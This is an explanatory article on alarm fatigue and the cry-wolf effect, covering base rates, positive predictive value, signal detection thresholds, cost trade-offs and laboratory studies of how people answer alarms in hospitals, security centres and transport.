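# Alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect: how people respond to automated alerts that are often false

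## What alarm fatigue and the cry-wolf effect are

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many alarms to respond to them less. The cry-wolf effect is the narrower case in which people respond less because earlier alarms from the same system were false. Both can affect nurses, pilots, network security analysts and anyone else who has to act on warnings from an automated system. Most writers on the subject use "alarm" and "alert" interchangeably to mean a signal that a dangerous condition may be present.

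On a general ward at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, each nurse looked after two to four children, some of them on monitors that tracked heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen. Most alarms also sent the nurse a text message containing only the room number and the word "monitor", so she had to go and look to find out whether a sensor had slipped or a child was short of oxygen. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work and judged that 1.0% of 1,431 alarms on the ward called for action. At that rate, a nurse who checked every alarm would make about a hundred trips for each alarm that needed action. She could not adjust the monitor's limits without a physician's order.

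### Where the two expressions come from

"Cry wolf" comes from the fable of the shepherd boy whose false alarms leave the villagers unwilling to come when a wolf appears. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, an article from an Australian research centre, the moral used to be that the boy will be right sooner or later, and is now that he is a liar. The older moral blames the villagers and the newer one blames the boy. Research on alarms is still divided in this way, with some of it aimed at correcting the people and some at correcting the system.

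The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the fable experimentally. In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) used the term "false alarm effect" and focused on credibility, which a warning system can lose and perhaps regain. Participants received a series of warnings, A, B and C, before an announced shock. In the basic version, they had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted as soon as Warning A began. The experiments tracked fear and protective action separately, because a person may stop acting on a warning but still be frightened by it.

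In the doctoral dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) applied the idea to people who handle alarms while busy with another task. One stated goal was to establish that the effect existed. By then the phrase was also used in military intelligence and disaster research. Grabo discusses a "cry-wolf syndrome" in *Warning Intelligence*, and Major and Atwood note in *Understanding the influence of the "cry wolf hypothesis" and "false alarm effect"* that writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

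The idea of alarm fatigue developed in hospitals. Issitt's *Alarm Fatigue* (2024) traces the first documented study to a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute, an American organisation now called ECRI. Official attention came much later. AAMI's *2011 Medical Device Alarms Summit* records a meeting that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, helped convene. In 2013 the Joint Commission named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in the serious alarm-related incidents it reviewed. The international standard for medical alarms was in its second edition by 2006, but it did not define alarm fatigue until a later amendment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020).

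Definitions of alarm fatigue differ. The IEC text says it occurs when frequent alarm signals desensitise the person who receives them. Ruskin and Bliss (2019), in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*, define it by behaviour, as slower or fewer responses after excessive alarms. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* reports that the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses bases its definition on sensory overload. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave no formal definition, so they assembled one that includes overload, emotional strain and reduced response. They also counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of them questionnaires. The choice of measure affects how to read the evidence, because a nurse can report great strain and still answer alarms promptly, or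 feel fine and ignore half of them.

The two terms overlap, but the cry-wolf effect has one cause, experience of false alarms, while alarm fatigue has several, and Michels and colleagues count an excess of *true* alarms among them. Each can therefore occur without the other. In the town of Carnation, where a warning siren had gone off falsely several times, a resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would probably panic, but would wait to find out whether it was real. Residents weren't overwhelmed by the number of alarms, but the repeated false ones had left her less ready to act, though still afraid. Breznitz's separate measures allowed for this difference between fear and action.

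### Four outcomes and four percentages

Every case an alarm system monitors is either dangerous or safe, and the system either sounds an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. In a dangerous case, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. In a safe case, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence. The table shows made-up counts for 1,000 patient-hours of monitoring, 20 of which contain a danger.

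| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 18 hits | 49 false alarms | 67 |
| **Silence** | 2 misses | 931 correct silences | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four percentages follow from these counts:

- The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm: 18 ÷ 20, or 90%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm: 49 ÷ 980, or 5%.
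- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true: 18 ÷ 67, or 27%.
- The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct: 931 ÷ 933, or 99.8%.

The false-alarm rate is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false. This monitor's false-alarm rate is 5% because it gives false alarms in 49 of 980 safe hours, but those 49 make up 73% of its 67 alarms. Safe hours vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a small share of them produces more false alarms than there are hits. The share of alarms that are false therefore depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the danger occurs among all the cases monitored. On a ward where 200 of the 1,000 hours were dangerous, the same monitor would give 180 hits and 40 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would be false.

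Even careful writers mix up the terms. Bonafide and colleagues mention psychology experiments on "high false-alarm rates", but the experiments they cite varied the share of alarms that were true. Weather researchers also use the term "false alarm ratio", which sounds like the false-alarm rate but means the share of warnings that are false.

The PPV and NPV matter most for human behaviour. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that people who work with an alarm system can learn these two values more or less accurately from experience, but not the hit rate and false-alarm rate. A nurse meets alarms one at a time and often finds out whether each was true, so she learns about the top row of the table. To estimate the false-alarm rate, she would also have to count the safe hours in which no alarm sounded. Her estimate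 of the PPV can also become outdated, because she may not find out whether an alarm she ignored was true.

### Alarms that are correct and still useless

On a ward, many true alarms are not worth having, though the table treats them all as if they were. For example, a monitor may correctly report that a child's heart rate has passed the limit when the child is only crying. An alarm that is correct but too unimportant to act on is called a nuisance alarm. False alarms and nuisance alarms are together called nonactionable alarms.

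On the Philadelphia ward, Bonafide and colleagues judged 38.9% of the alarms valid, meaning that the monitor had correctly reported the child's condition, but only 1.0% called for action. Of the 266 heart-rate alarms, 87.2% were valid and none called for action. A better sensor would have prevented hardly any of these valid alarms, because the sensor was already working. The problem was the alarm limits, or the decision to monitor the child at all.

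Studies define actionable alarms differently, so their percentages are not always comparable. Under the IEC definition, a hypothetical panel of experts judges whether an alarm is actionable, and assessing the patient counts as an action. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, count an alarm as actionable only if staff intervened to counteract a deterioration, so an alarm that only leads staff to check the patient can be actionable under the IEC definition but not under theirs. Definitions of "nuisance" also vary. The IEC term covers any signal that does more harm than good, including false ones. Ruskin and Bliss follow a scheme in which a nuisance alarm is one that would matter in another context, such as a low-pressure alarm from an arterial catheter triggered by inflating a blood-pressure cuff.

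### Why designers set the threshold low

Every detector needs a threshold, the strength of evidence at which it gives an alarm. On a bedside monitor, the threshold is set as a limit on a measurement. If a monitor alarms when blood oxygen falls below 88% and someone raises that limit to 94%, it will now alarm on weaker evidence of trouble. Raising the limit therefore lowers the threshold and makes the monitor more sensitive.

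Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. In the table above, a lower threshold might turn both misses into hits, but it would also turn some of the 931 correct silences into false alarms. With both misses caught and 100 more false alarms, the hit rate would rise from 90% to 100% and the PPV would fall from 27% to 12%.

Designers of safety systems usually accept that trade-off because a missed event can kill someone, while a false alarm seems to cause only a short walk. Ruskin and Bliss report that makers of medical equipment choose sensitive default settings to avoid missing true events, so most alarms have a low PPV and staff often ignore them.

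The designers' reasoning holds only if people keep responding to alerts. In the standard calculation, a forecaster should warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of taking precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004) modeled weather warnings in which compliance fell as false alarms became more common, and found that warning only at a higher probability could make the forecasts more valuable. The benefit was greatest for users who were moderately intolerant of false alarms. How well the result applies outside the model depends on how steeply real people's compliance falls.

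### Compliance and reliance

People depend on an alarm system in two ways, and errors can damage either. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alarm, and reliance means not acting while it is silent. The ward nurse complies when she goes to the room after her phone buzzes. She relies on the monitor when she stays with another patient because the phone is quiet. If she looks in every ten minutes even when the phone is quiet, she is relying on the monitor less, though she may still answer each alarm at once.

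Meyer drew the distinction between compliance and reliance from an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it into a general account in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In that account the two are independent, with false alarms mainly reducing compliance and misses mainly reducing reliance. Manzey and colleagues note that some later experiments support this, but that in others false alarms reduced reliance as well. If false alarms do reduce both, a very sensitive detector does more harm than its designers expect, because people also stop trusting it when it is silent.

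Compliance and reliance are not good in themselves. Someone who complies with every alarm from a system that is nearly always wrong may be wasting effort needed elsewhere. The cry-wolf effect can be a dangerous habit, but it can also be a sensible adjustment to a bad alarm.

### Three processes behind a falling response

At least three processes can weaken people's response to alarms. They look alike to an observer because in each case people respond late or not at all.

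One is learned discounting, in which people notice that the alarms are usually wrong and give them less weight. This is the cry-wolf effect in the strict sense, and it depends on the *share* of alarms that are false. A handful of false alarms can be enough, as with the siren in Carnation. If discounting is the cause, the response should recover when the system becomes more accurate, when people can check an alarm against other evidence, or when someone explains what went wrong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends such explanations for public warnings, on the grounds that openness from the agencies responsible can reduce scepticism.

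People can also pay less attention to a signal as it repeats, whatever they believe about it. Psychologists call a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus habituation, and the desensitisation in the IEC definition is close to this. A desensitised nurse may not perceive the alarm at all, which is different from hearing it and deciding that it is probably nothing. True alarms cause as much habituation as false ones if they sound the same. Explanations should do little to reduce it, but a new sound or a long quiet period should help.

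Alarms also go unanswered because staff lack time. The IEC term "alarm flood" describes people receiving more signals in a period than they can manage appropriately. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. If each took two minutes to handle, one patient's alarms would create more than 24 hours of work a day, so even a nurse who noticed and trusted every alarm would leave some unanswered. More staff, fewer alarms of any kind, or ranking alarms by urgency should help. Overload should also ease quickly when the workload falls. In the interviews with intensive-care nurses for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, overload came and went with staffing, the patients' condition and the nurse's own state.

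A remedy for one cause of poor response to alarms can make another cause worse. Suppose that a hospital switches off half of its alarms at random. Nurses would have more time and hear less repetition, so they should respond better if the cause is overload or fading attention. The share of alarms that are true (the PPV) would stay the same, so nurses should continue to discount them. Now suppose that the hospital adds realistic drills, each of which requires a response and so counts as a true alarm. The drills should rebuild trust but worsen overload and fading attention.

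The processes are hard to separate on a working ward because a low alarm threshold contributes to all of them. Bonafide and colleagues measured exposure by the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, and a high number means more experience of useless alarms, more repetition and more work at the same time. An experimenter can hold the number of alarms fixed and vary only the share that are true. Hospitals mostly try to reduce the number and hope that the other problems will ease as a result. Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether having fewer nonactionable alarms, or a higher PPV, reduces alarm fatigue.

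## Why most alarms about rare dangers are false, and when ignoring them pays

In the made-up example of patient monitoring, danger was present in 1 of every 50 hours, and most of the alarms were still false. Bombs in luggage, intruders on a computer network and imminent car crashes are far rarer. Even an excellent detector of such dangers gives mostly false alarms, and a person who ignores the alarms may be acting sensibly.

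### How the base rate limits the PPV

Suppose that a detector with hit rate h and false-alarm rate f monitors N cases, and that a share b of them (the base rate) are dangerous. There are b × N dangerous cases, and the detector gives an alarm in h × b × N of them. There are (1 − b) × N safe cases, and it gives an alarm in f × (1 − b) × N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the PPV, and N cancels:

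PPV = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases. If 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, a million cases include 100 dangerous ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also gives 9,999 false alarms, which is 1% of the 999,900 safe cases. The PPV is 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1%. If 1 case in 10 is dangerous, the same detector gives 99,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones in a million cases, and the PPV is about 92%.

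In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) works through the first set of figures as a medical test and reports being surprised by the answer. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the danger is.

The formula is easier to reason with when written as odds. The odds that an alarm is true are the odds of danger before the alarm multiplied by h/f. In the example, multiplying odds of 1 to 9,999 by 99 gives 1 to 101. For half of the alarms to be true, h/f would have to be 9,999. Since h cannot exceed 100%, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change the PPV.

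Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that the PPV, the share of warnings that are true, is often low even when a very good detector gives warnings only on strong evidence. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that few of a car's collision warnings would be true, because drivers are so seldom about to crash. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, described an extreme case in which the US Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would have given an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

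Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and gives a false alarm on 1 safe record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions instead, the PPV falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the PPV drops to about 2% even with a perfect hit rate. Axelsson concluded that the limit on such systems is their ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise attacks.

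Axelsson had to assume the base rate, but later measurements are no more encouraging. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

### What a stricter threshold costs

An obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence before the detector gives an alarm. But according to signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals and psychologists later adopted, this also makes the detector miss more real dangers.

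Swets and colleagues explain the theory with a simplified example of eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 must come from a diseased eye, but a reading of 25 could come from either. A clinic that diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and misdiagnose some healthy ones. Because the two ranges overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

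The theory usually treats the two groups as bell curves of equal width and describes a detector with two numbers. The first, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, so a larger d′ means less overlap. The second, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, negative if the threshold is lower and positive if it is higher. The technical name for d′ is "sensitivity", which is confusing because people usually call an alarm sensitive when it goes off easily, and that depends on c.

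A detector with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a d′ of 4.65 and a c of zero. Assuming 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous, the table shows how this detector would perform at two other thresholds and how a better detector would perform.

| Detector | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 4.65, low threshold | −0.76 | 99.9% | 5.9% | 0.17% |
| d′ = 4.65, middle threshold | 0 | 99% | 1% | 1.0% |
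| d′ = 4.65, high threshold | 0.99 | 91% | 0.046% | 17% |
| d′ = 6, middle threshold | 0 | 99.9% | 0.13% | 6.9% |

Raising the original detector's threshold from middle to high increases the PPV from 1% to 17%, but the detector then misses nine dangers in every hundred instead of one. Lowering the threshold nearly eliminates misses but produces almost six times as many false alarms. Only the detector with the larger d′ has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the original at its middle threshold.

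Swets and colleagues describe a study in which general radiologists in community hospitals read mammograms in their usual way, then read them again months later with a checklist of visual features and a statistical estimate of the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%.

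Such gains usually require better sensors, more data or better ways of combining it. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, point out that users can do little to improve a detector's ability to discriminate but can easily change its threshold. It therefore helps to know where to set the threshold, which depends on how much harm false alarms and misses do.

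### When an alarm is worth answering

Let C be the cost of a needless response, and let L be the loss when a true alarm goes unanswered. Suppose that a share p of the alarms are true, so that p is the PPV. Answering an alarm wastes C if the alarm is false, for an average cost of (1 − p) × C. Ignoring it loses L if the alarm is true, for an average cost of p × L. Answering is therefore the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

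PPV > C / (C + L)

Botzer and colleagues give a more general form of the comparison behind this rule and credit it to Meyer's 2004 account of hazard warnings. The forecaster's standard rule, cost divided by loss, is equivalent but accounts for the cost differently. A forecaster counts the cost of precautions whether or not the storm comes, while L here is the loss minus the cost of a response.

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and a person should ignore alarms that are more often false than true. If an unanswered true alarm is 100 times as bad as a needless response, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. On the Philadelphia ward, where 1.0% of alarms called for action, answering every alarm was worthwhile only if an unanswered true alarm was at least 99 times as bad as a wasted trip. That seems likely for a child short of oxygen, though a wasted trip also takes the nurse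 away from another child.

The same costs determine the best threshold. The formula that Swets and colleagues give for it reduces, in these terms, to:

best likelihood ratio = (1 − b)/b × C/L

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is in a dangerous case than in a safe one. The detector should give an alarm whenever the ratio exceeds this value. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and L = 100C, the best value is about 100. For the detector with a d′ of 4.65, that corresponds to the high threshold in the table.

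Among a million cases, 100 are dangerous, so having no detector would mean a loss of 100 × 100C, or 10,000C. With the threshold in the middle and a person answering every alarm, one miss and 9,999 needless responses bring the loss to 10,099C, so a detector that is right 99% of the time is slightly worse than no detector. With the high threshold, about nine misses and 456 needless responses bring it to about 1,360C.

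Every alarm from a threshold set by this formula is worth answering. Evidence exactly at the threshold makes the danger just probable enough to justify a response, and stronger evidence makes it more probable. So if people do better by ignoring every alarm from a system, whoever set the threshold assumed a different base rate, weighed the consequences differently, or didn't calculate it at all.

Swets and colleagues found an example of thresholds set for the wrong base rate in blood tests for HIV. Manufacturers chose the thresholds when the tests screened donated blood, and left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The estimated infection rate ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If errors did the same harm in every group, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would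 range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

Letting users choose the threshold may not solve the problem. Botzer and colleagues told participants how common faults were and what each outcome was worth, then had them set the threshold of a warning system in a simulated quality-control task. The participants' settings were not optimal, but they came closest when participants could also see the PPV and NPV each setting would produce. Earlier experiments had found that people choose less extreme thresholds than they should. The best threshold for a rare danger is usually very high, so people with this tendency would set it too low and get too many false alarms.

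### Answering all, none or some

To someone who knows only that an alarm has sounded, every alarm is equally likely to be true, so if one is worth answering, all of them are. As Manzey and colleagues explain, a person who minimizes expected losses will therefore answer every alarm or none. Most researchers call this all-or-none pattern extreme responding.

Many people in experiments instead respond to about the share of alarms they believe to be true, a habit known as probability matching. If they believe 25% of alarms are true, they respond to about 25% of them. Without other evidence, they can't pick out the right 25%, though the habit may feel like a fair compromise.

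If a share p of alarms are true and a person answers the same share at random, they correctly answer a true alarm in p² of cases and correctly ignore a false one in (1 − p)² of cases. Their total share of correct decisions is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.25 that is 62.5%, while ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time. The table compares three policies for 400 alarms, of which 100 are true.

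| Policy | True alarms answered | Needless responses | Correct decisions | Cost if L = C | Cost if L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 100 | 300 | 25% | 300C | 300C |
| Ignore all | 0 | 0 | 75% | 100C | 10,000C |
| Match | 25 | 75 | 62.5% | 150C | 7,575C |

Matching is never the best policy. A person who matches is in effect choosing at random between answering and ignoring, so the average loss always lies between the losses from answering every alarm and from ignoring every alarm. When L = C, the matcher should have ignored them all. When L = 100C, the matcher should have answered them all, and matching makes the average loss 25 times as large. The percentage of correct decisions is a poor guide in that second case because it counts a needless trip and an unanswered emergency as equal mistakes. It ranks answering everything as the worst policy, even though that policy has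 by far the smallest average loss.

There are good reasons to answer only some alarms, but none justifies choosing them at random in proportion to the PPV. If alarms differ in some visible way, such as their location or the time since the last one, each group has its own PPV and the cut-off applies to each group separately. For example, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network alarms, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. A cross-check also gives people a reason to treat one alarm differently from another.

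The calculation also assumes that C stays the same however many alarms a person answers. For a busy nurse, C may be higher for the tenth trip in an hour than for the first, because by then she is leaving urgent work undone. She might reasonably answer alarms until the next trip is no longer worth it. It can also be worth answering a few alarms just to find out whether the PPV has changed.

### When one person bears the cost and another bears the loss

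So far the same person has borne both C and L, but at work they often fall on different people. A guard who walks across a site to check an alarm bears all of C. If the guard stays put and a burglar is there, the owner bears most of L.

Suppose that an unanswered true alarm is ten times as bad for the guard as a needless walk, perhaps because of a reprimand, and 1,000 times as bad for the owner. The guard then does better by answering alarms only if more than 1/11 of them, or about 9%, are true. For the owner, the cut-off is about 0.1%. If 1% of alarms are true, the guard does better by ignoring them all, but the owner does better if the guard answers them all, even though they agree about the PPV. Explaining the base rate to the guard won't change his decision, since he has already taken it into account.

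*Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) describes a similar problem in medicine. Doctors and institutions balance misses against false alarms, knowingly or not, and it is often unclear whether that balance fits the values of the people affected.

The people who choose thresholds have their own incentives. Designers prefer false alarms to misses, which Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) call the fail-safe approach in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, and purchase contracts can reinforce that preference. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning the false-alarm rate, and manufacturers were willing to comply. Such a contract leaves out C, though pilots and air traffic controllers still bear it.

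People can respond well to the incentives they face. Getty and colleagues offered participants bonuses and penalties for their performance, and judged the participants' responses to warnings of different PPVs essentially optimal for those incentives. An employer who wants more alarms answered might therefore do better to change the incentives than to urge vigilance. In the example, the owner could raise the PPV above 9%, or make the walk less of a burden for the guard by scheduling time for it. A harsher penalty could also work, but at a PPV of 1% it would have to make ignoring a true alarm at least 99 times as bad for the guard as a needless walk, and someone would have to discover that the ignored alarm was true.

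Experience is unlikely to change the guard's mind. If 1% of alarms are true, a guard who ignores 50 of them has about a 60% chance of never ignoring a true one. A company with 1,000 such guards would leave about 500 true alarms unanswered.

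## Laboratory experiments on how often and how fast people respond

An experimenter can set the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value, or PPV), give participants no other evidence, and count how many alarms they answer. Some participants answer every alarm or none, as minimising losses requires, but many answer only some of the alarms, and answer more of them when the PPV is higher. Studies disagree about how common each pattern is, partly because both can produce the same group average.

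### Answering in proportion to the PPV

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, sounded alarms while 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task that required thought and manual control. The sounds came from civilian aircraft cockpits and had three levels of urgency, marked by a green, yellow or red light. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The students knew the percentage but could not check individual alarms, and they had 15 seconds to respond to each one, according to Gil, Multer and Yeh (2009), in *Effects of Active Warning Reliability on Motorist Compliance at Highway-Railroad Grade Crossings*.

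About 90% of the students matched, answering more of the alarms when more of them were true. The other 10% or so, as Gil and colleagues describe the results, answered every alarm when 75% were true and none when 25% were. Overall, the students tended to answer a larger share of the alarms than the share that was true.

Factors other than the PPV also affected responses. The dissertation by Bliss, which also had 138 students and probably describes the same experiment, reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects on how often, how fast and how accurately people responded. In *Combating Cry Wolf*, Fallon (2004) used spoken alarms and found that people reacted more appropriately to the ones they perceived as urgent, which lessened the cry-wolf effect. It makes sense to take urgency into account because it can indicate how bad it would be to ignore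 a true alarm, even though it isn't evidence that the alarm is true.

### How fast people respond

Getty and colleagues measured how long people took to respond to a warning while they tracked a target on a computer. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that were true, took five values from 0.25 to 0.75. Bonuses rewarded accurate tracking and fast responses to true warnings. Participants found out whether each warning had been true.

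At high PPVs most responses were quick, and at 0.25 most were slow. Later summaries differ about where the change came. According to Manzey and colleagues, quick responses predominated at 0.39 and above, while Gil and colleagues describe responses as quick from 0.50. In their original summary, Getty and colleagues reported that response times at middle-to-low PPVs fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. This may explain the disagreement, since readers could reasonably call such a mix either quick or slow.

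Experiments with a time limit can count slow responses as missing ones. If the limit is 15 seconds, someone who would have responded after 16 is counted as not responding. A security analyst may have hours to deal with an alert while a pilot may have only seconds, so a delay that is harmless in the first job can be as bad as ignoring the alarm in the second.

### What a group average can hide

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs and looked at each person's responses as well as the averages. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. They had to work out by subtraction how much of a chemical to order, and to respond to a detector that checked containers of the finished product. A green light meant the product was acceptable, and a red light was an alarm. The student had five seconds to send the container for rework,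 which took a couple of mouse clicks, or let it pass. Students could not check whether the light was right.

The detector had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which moved the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9. Students gained two points for each correct decision and lost two for each wrong one, so alarms were worth answering only if the PPV was above 0.5. Each student first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then saw a table of the detector's actual hits, misses and false alarms, so they had a good idea of the PPV when the experiment began.

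The experiment had two blocks of 100 containers. By the second block, students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) of 0.1 answered about 16% of them, and students with a PPV of 0.7 or 0.9 answered almost all of them. At PPVs up to 0.5, the averages looked like nearly perfect probability matching, with response rates about equal to the PPV.

Individual results looked quite different. Manzey and colleagues counted students as all-or-none responders if they answered at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, and described everyone else's strategy as mixed. The table shows the second block. The counts for each PPV follow from the group sizes and test statistics in the paper.

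| PPV | Students | Ignored nearly all | Mixed | Answered nearly all | Average response rate of mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 students with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored nearly all alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all. The group with a PPV of 0.3 shows how this mix can produce an average that looks like matching. If the five students who ignored nearly all alarms answered none, the one who answered nearly all answered every one, and the other five averaged 47%, the group average is (5 × 0% + 5 × 47% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 11, or about 30%. Matching predicts the same average, but six of the 11 students were far from 30% and the other five averaged well above it.

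The mixers' average response rate was above the PPV in every group that had mixers. At a PPV of 0.3 the difference was not statistically significant, but a test on five people can detect only a large difference. At 0.1 some of the excess comes from the definition of a mixer, because a student who answered exactly 10% of alarms would count as ignoring nearly all of them. For the same reason, some of the seven students counted as ignoring nearly all alarms may have been matching their response rate to the PPV. At PPVs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, where the strategies are easier to tell apart, 17 of the 34 students were all-or-none responders and 17 were mixers.

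This is far from the 10% of all-or-none responders that Bliss and colleagues found over nearly the same range of PPVs. The students in the chemical plant had more help working out the best strategy, since they practised with feedback and saw the detector's true record. Their responses also became more extreme from the first block to the second, which suggests that some people start by mixing responses and later settle on one. The percentage also depends on the definition, since a student who answers 95% of alarms is an all-or-none responder under the 90% rule but not under a rule that requires every alarm or none.

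Bliss later found that the share of all-or-none responders varied widely. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of his 2003 review of his own experiments, the share was between 0 and 12% when participants could check whether an alarm was true, but as high as 52% when they could not. The lack of a check can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the 1995 experiment could not check either, and only about 10% of them were all-or-none responders. The review also covered only PPVs from 0.50 to 0.75. At those values, all-or-none responders will mostly answer every alarm, so the review provides little evidence about people who ignore every alarm.

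A small experiment on railway crossings found the same blending of strategies. Gil and colleagues showed eight employees of a US government transport research centre pictures of a crossing with its gate down and red light on. The participants chose to stop or proceed 300 times at each of eight PPVs from 0.23 to 0.97, and learned after each choice whether it was correct. On average, they stopped at 33% of true warnings at the lowest PPV and 98% at the highest. These averages correlated almost perfectly with the PPV, and the researchers concluded that participants were matching, with some overshoot.

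Their figures for individuals make that doubtful. At a PPV of 0.23, one person stopped at 7% of true warnings and another at 79%. A third person stopped at 37% when the PPV was 0.40 and at 99% when it was 0.60. That looks more like switching from one policy to another than adjusting gradually.

Gil and colleagues also report that participants could tell true warnings from false ones when the PPV was 0.97, although nothing in the pictures distinguished them. This is probably an artefact of how d′ was calculated. All eight participants were recorded as stopping for exactly 90% of false warnings at that PPV. There were only about ten such warnings, and researchers often adjust a perfect score slightly before calculating d′, which would turn ten stops out of ten into nine.

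### Discounting without overload

People may respond to fewer alarms because they have learned to discount them, have habituated to them or are overloaded. The chemical-plant experiment helps to separate these causes. At the hit and false-alarm rates that Manzey and colleagues used, students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 received about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.9 received about 72. The first group ignored most of their alarms, while the second group answered nearly all of theirs. Repetition or overload should have made the second group answer a smaller share, so the difference came from the share of alarms that were false.

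Students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less also completed more chemical orders than the others, because ignoring alarms saved them time. At a PPV of exactly 0.5, answering and ignoring alarms earned the same points on average in the alarm task, so the time saved made ignoring them the better policy.

The false alarms did not make students distrust the green light. In the groups with PPVs of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, where 86% to 98% of green lights were correct, every student left nearly all of them alone. This fits Meyer's view that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, not reliance. But the base rate changed both the PPV and the NPV, and Manzey and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test this view.

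### Why people answer only some alarms

People also match probabilities in tasks that don't involve alarms. Ellerby and Tunney (2019), in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, give the example of a die with four red sides and two green ones. Many people predict red on about two-thirds of the rolls, although they would be right more often if they always predicted red. A wrong prediction here isn't dangerous, so fear of missing an emergency can't be the only reason people match.

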